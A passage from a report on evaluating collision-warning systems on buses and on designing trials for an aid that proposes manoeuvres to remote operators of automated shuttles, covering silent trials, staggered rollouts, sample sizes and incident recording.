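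The researchers projected the financial savings from $53.2 million in insurance claims from 2004 to 2016. They judged that $34.6 million came from collisions the system might have affected, and assumed that the cost of claims would fall by the same percentages as the warnings, which gave a saving of about $20 million. Collisions need not fall by the same percentages as warnings, so this figure is not a lower bound, although the researchers call it one. At the rate on the active buses, there would be about 76,000 forward-collision warnings for every reportable collision. Drivers could avoid most of the situations that trigger warnings and still have the same number of collisions.

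A trial should also count injuries on board. Slips and falls cost $7.6 million in the claims, nearly half as much as collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. An aid that caused more hard braking could increase claims for falls while reducing claims for collisions.

Drivers were surveyed about the system three times, and 37% of the responses were that it was helpful and 63% that it was distracting. Their most frequent complaint was false alarms about people at bus stops or on pavements, yet in a video check of 6,070 warnings, only 3.2% were classed as false. Much of the difference probably comes from how "false" was defined. A warning about a person waiting at a stop may be correct, because the person is in front of the approaching bus, but the driver is already about to brake and doesn't need it.

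### The larger study that became a silent trial

After the pilot, Pierce Transit, one of the participating agencies, planned to install warning systems on all 176 of its 40-foot buses. Even that study would probably have recorded too few collisions to show whether the warnings reduced them, since the agency's buses had only six reportable collisions in 2015. The supplier then withdrew. According to the Federal Transit Administration's *Pierce Transit Automated Collision Avoidance and Mitigation Safety Research and Demonstration Project* (2022), Pierce Transit instead fitted 30 buses with a laser-based system that could also apply the brakes. It left both the warnings and the braking switched off, partly because the bus manufacturer was not available to confirm that the system was safe to use.

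The buses drove 930,091 miles while the system logged what it would have done. It would have warned drivers about 1.2 times an hour. Researchers checked three months of data from four buses and classed 2,320 of 2,481 warnings (93.5%) as false.

Nearly 60% of the false warnings counted as false because the bus never braked hard. By that definition, a sensible warning counts as false if the driver slows down gently in good time. The new system was therefore not necessarily 29 times worse than Shield+. The project did not produce a conclusive evaluation, as the Federal Transit Administration acknowledges, but the project did spare drivers about one doubtful warning an hour.

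### Before and after in Virginia

Goodall and Ohlms (2022) used a better comparison in *Evaluation of a Transit Bus Collision Avoidance Warning System in Virginia*. They studied Shield+ on 51 buses at nine agencies. Most agencies first ran it silently, then switched on the warnings. Six agencies had enough data for a comparison. The table's middle columns give collision warnings per 100 kilometres.

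| Agency | Equipped buses | Silent | Live | Change in collision warnings | Change in aggressive driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynchburg | 2 | 11.7 | 2.8 | −76% | +41% |
| Alexandria | 19 | 15.0 | 8.2 | −45% | +326% |
| Blacksburg | 5 | 27.0 | 21.0 | −22% | −6% |
| Washington, D.C. area | 5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0% | −18% |
| Harrisonburg | 2 | 34.3 | 36.6 | +7% | −60% |
| Hampton Roads | 10 | 5.9 | 6.6 | +11% | −13% |

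The largest reductions come from very few buses. Lynchburg had two buses, and only two of Alexandria's 19 had a silent period. The ten buses in Hampton Roads recorded slightly more collision warnings once drivers could see them.

In Lynchburg and Alexandria, collision warnings fell but aggressive driving, such as very hard braking or steering, increased, though from a very low rate in Alexandria. Goodall and Ohlms suggest that some drivers may have braked or steered sharply to avoid an alert or in response to one. A researcher who counted only collision warnings would have missed the increase in aggressive driving.

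The significance tests compare daily rates for each bus. Days on the same bus and route resemble one another, so the tests probably overstate how certain the results are. Two buses at a rural agency gave no warnings throughout, but the researchers excluded them because it was unclear whether the system was working properly. The analysis therefore has no comparison group without warnings. The researchers did allow for university terms, which greatly change the number of pedestrians.

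In a survey that asked about helpfulness and distraction separately, 70% of Virginia's drivers called the system helpful and 76% called it distracting. The Washington State survey used a single scale from helpful to distracting, which may explain much of the difference in the ratings. Satisfaction scores are hard to interpret without the wording of the question.

Goodall and Ohlms also summarise trials elsewhere. In Miami-Dade County, five of ten equipped buses gave drivers no warnings, for comparison. Driving improved on several measures, but drivers' acceptance was low. A trial of five buses in Houston had not found a significant reduction in collisions. In London, 66 buses reportedly had 29% fewer collisions, the only fall reported among these trials, but Goodall and Ohlms don't say how many collisions there were or what the comparison was. To detect a fall of that size reliably, a trial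 would need about 160 collisions in the group without warnings.

### Why results from drivers transfer only partly

Spears and colleagues suggest that drivers with active warnings learned to anticipate the situations that triggered them. For example, they might keep a longer distance from the car ahead and so receive fewer warnings a month later. This can't happen in the same way on an automated shuttle, because its software sets the following distance and doesn't adjust its driving when an operator in a control room sees an alert.

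The timing of the alerts also differs. Shield+ warned a driver who was already watching the road and holding the wheel, a second or two before a possible impact. A remote operator gets an alert about a vehicle that has usually stopped, and then has to understand an unfamiliar street. The driver's most likely mistake is reacting too late, while the remote operator may also approve something unsafe. Martelaro and colleagues recommend federal research into the new tasks and stresses that supervision and emergency takeover place on transit staff. Results from ordinary driving can't provide this information.

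An on-board safety operator's job resembles a bus driver's, but the operator also has to judge whether the automation has already detected a hazard. A warning might help the operator take over sooner, or it might prompt an unnecessary takeover.

The trials' practical lessons transfer better. The trials showed that a silent period is feasible on buses in service, that people may dislike an aid that changes their behaviour, and that two agencies can get opposite results from the same equipment. The Chicago headway trial also took place in ordinary service, but it measured waiting times, not injuries.

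### Four ways to test an aid

A simulator is the safest place to show operators wrong advice. The participants should be professional staff who have used the aid long enough to trust it, and the wrong proposals should be rare, although this makes the study longer. Researchers need about 200 wrong proposals in each group to distinguish a group that misses 20% of them from one that misses 10%. If one proposal in 50 is wrong and each proposal takes a minute to assess, 40 operators per group would need about four hours each. If one in 500 is wrong, each operator would need a full working week. Participants also know that nobody can get hurt, which may make them bolder or more careful than usual.

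Researchers can instead replay real requests from the agency's records. Operators answer the same requests with and without the aid, and experts decide beforehand which answers are safe. This tests the aid with real streets, weather and poor camera angles. But if the shuttle originally pulled out and the operator now chooses to wait, the recording can't show what would have happened. The records also omit problems for which nobody asked for help.

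In a silent trial, the aid runs on live data, but its advice goes into a log that operators can't see. Researchers can compare the logged advice with what the operator did and examine the disagreements. They should also check a sample of the agreements, since the aid and the operator can both be wrong. This is a good way to find out how often the advice is right in service without exposing anyone to bad advice. It can't show whether operators would follow the advice or stop checking the street themselves.

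A staggered introduction tests the aid together with the people who use it. Depots start using the aid one after another, in random order, and researchers compare those that have it with those still waiting in the same weeks, so that snow or a school holiday affects both groups. All depots eventually get the aid, which makes agencies more willing to take part. The main weakness is the small number of depots, because even thousands of requests from two depots are evidence from only two workplaces.

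An agency should start with the silent trial and the simulator, since either could reveal a bad aid before it reaches the street.

### A study with six depots

The following study would test an aid that proposes manoeuvres to remote operators. It would include six depots, each with ten shuttles and its own control desk. If each shuttle requests help once every two hours over a 16-hour day, each depot would handle 80 requests a day.

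For the first four weeks, the aid runs silently at all six depots. Every four weeks after that, one more depot starts to use it, in an order the researchers draw by lot. After 28 weeks, every depot has used it for at least four weeks. The agency installs any update to the driving software at every depot on the same day.

The main outcome is the number of unsafe approvals per 1,000 requests. The researchers define "unsafe" before the study starts, for example as a manoeuvre that leaves a gap of less than three seconds to an oncoming road user, or that enters a lane the cameras couldn't show to be clear. Reviewers judge recordings of the street without seeing the operator's screen, so they don't know whether the aid was in use.

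During the 20 weeks when some depots have the aid and others don't, the reviewers watch 10,000 requests from each group. If 1% of approvals are unsafe without the aid and the aid halves that rate, they will find about 100 unsafe approvals in the group without it and 50 in the group with it. This is more than twice the 46 and 23 that the earlier calculation requires. The study needs the extra cases because requests from the same depot resemble one another. Six depots may still be too few, and the silent weeks would show how much the depots differ before the agency commits itself.

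The researchers also record:

- how long each shuttle stands, with separate figures for dangerous places such as tram tracks
- needless refusals, and requests that nobody answers in time
- near misses and hard braking
- passenger falls, collisions and other injuries.

They investigate every injury and collision but don't expect enough of them for a statistical test.

An independent panel pauses the aid at every depot as soon as a collision or injury occurs during a manoeuvre that the aid proposed, and keeps it off until the cause is clear. The panel also checks the unsafe approvals every four weeks. Because the reviewers watch equal numbers of requests from each side, an aid that makes no difference should account for about half of the unsafe approvals. The panel stops the study if a share as large as the aid's would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, for example 22 or more out of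 30. With five checks, a harmless aid has at most a 5% chance of being stopped by mistake.

The panel does not stop a trial early for good results. Trials stopped when results look good tend to exaggerate the benefit, and operators may take months to become careless, which a shortened trial could miss.

A study that finds no difference could still miss a real increase in unsafe approvals. If reviewers found 100 unsafe approvals with the aid and 100 without it, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from 0.76 to 1.32, so an increase of almost a third would still be possible. Allowing for similarities within depots would widen the interval. An agency that wants the aid mainly for speed should therefore decide beforehand how large an increase it must rule out, and plan a larger study if necessary.

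### What control centres and regulators record

Control centres already produce much of the data for such a study. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations*, draw on visits to automated vehicle control centres and on experience in fields such as aviation and healthcare. Their report for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, proposes ten measures. They include:

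- the time taken to respond to a stopped vehicle
- collisions that involve remote assistance
- forced minimal risk manoeuvres
- disruptions to emergency responders
- repeated incidents
- periods when the control centre is out of action.

An agency should also count unsafe approvals that caused no harm, which the ten do not include. In the example of 100,000 requests, the aid would improve the response time, but the three extra collisions might take years to appear. Most of the 1,000 extra unsafe approvals would go unnoticed unless somebody reviewed the recordings.

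Rudin and colleagues recommend treating remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it doesn't introduce safety risks. This means the operating company has to provide that evidence, and a few months without incidents would not be enough.

Public incident data are much less useful for judging human assistance. The Federal Transit Administration's national database counts collisions, deaths and injuries on American transit, but it includes only events that meet certain thresholds, such as an injury that requires transport to medical care. The US transport department also publishes records of individual major events. The Pierce Transit report recommends adding fields for whether a bus had a collision-avoidance aid and whether it was working at the time. The researchers had hoped to match past collisions with the technology's capabilities, but many records did not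 give the point of impact on the bus.

For a remotely supervised shuttle, a useful record would also include whether a person was assisting, what the aid proposed, what the person approved and how old the video was. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes crash reports for automated vehicles, but these don't show how many requests for remote assistance ended well. The companies that Senator Markey questioned did not disclose their intervention rates, so outsiders can't tell whether five collisions during remote assistance came from 10,000 requests or ten million.
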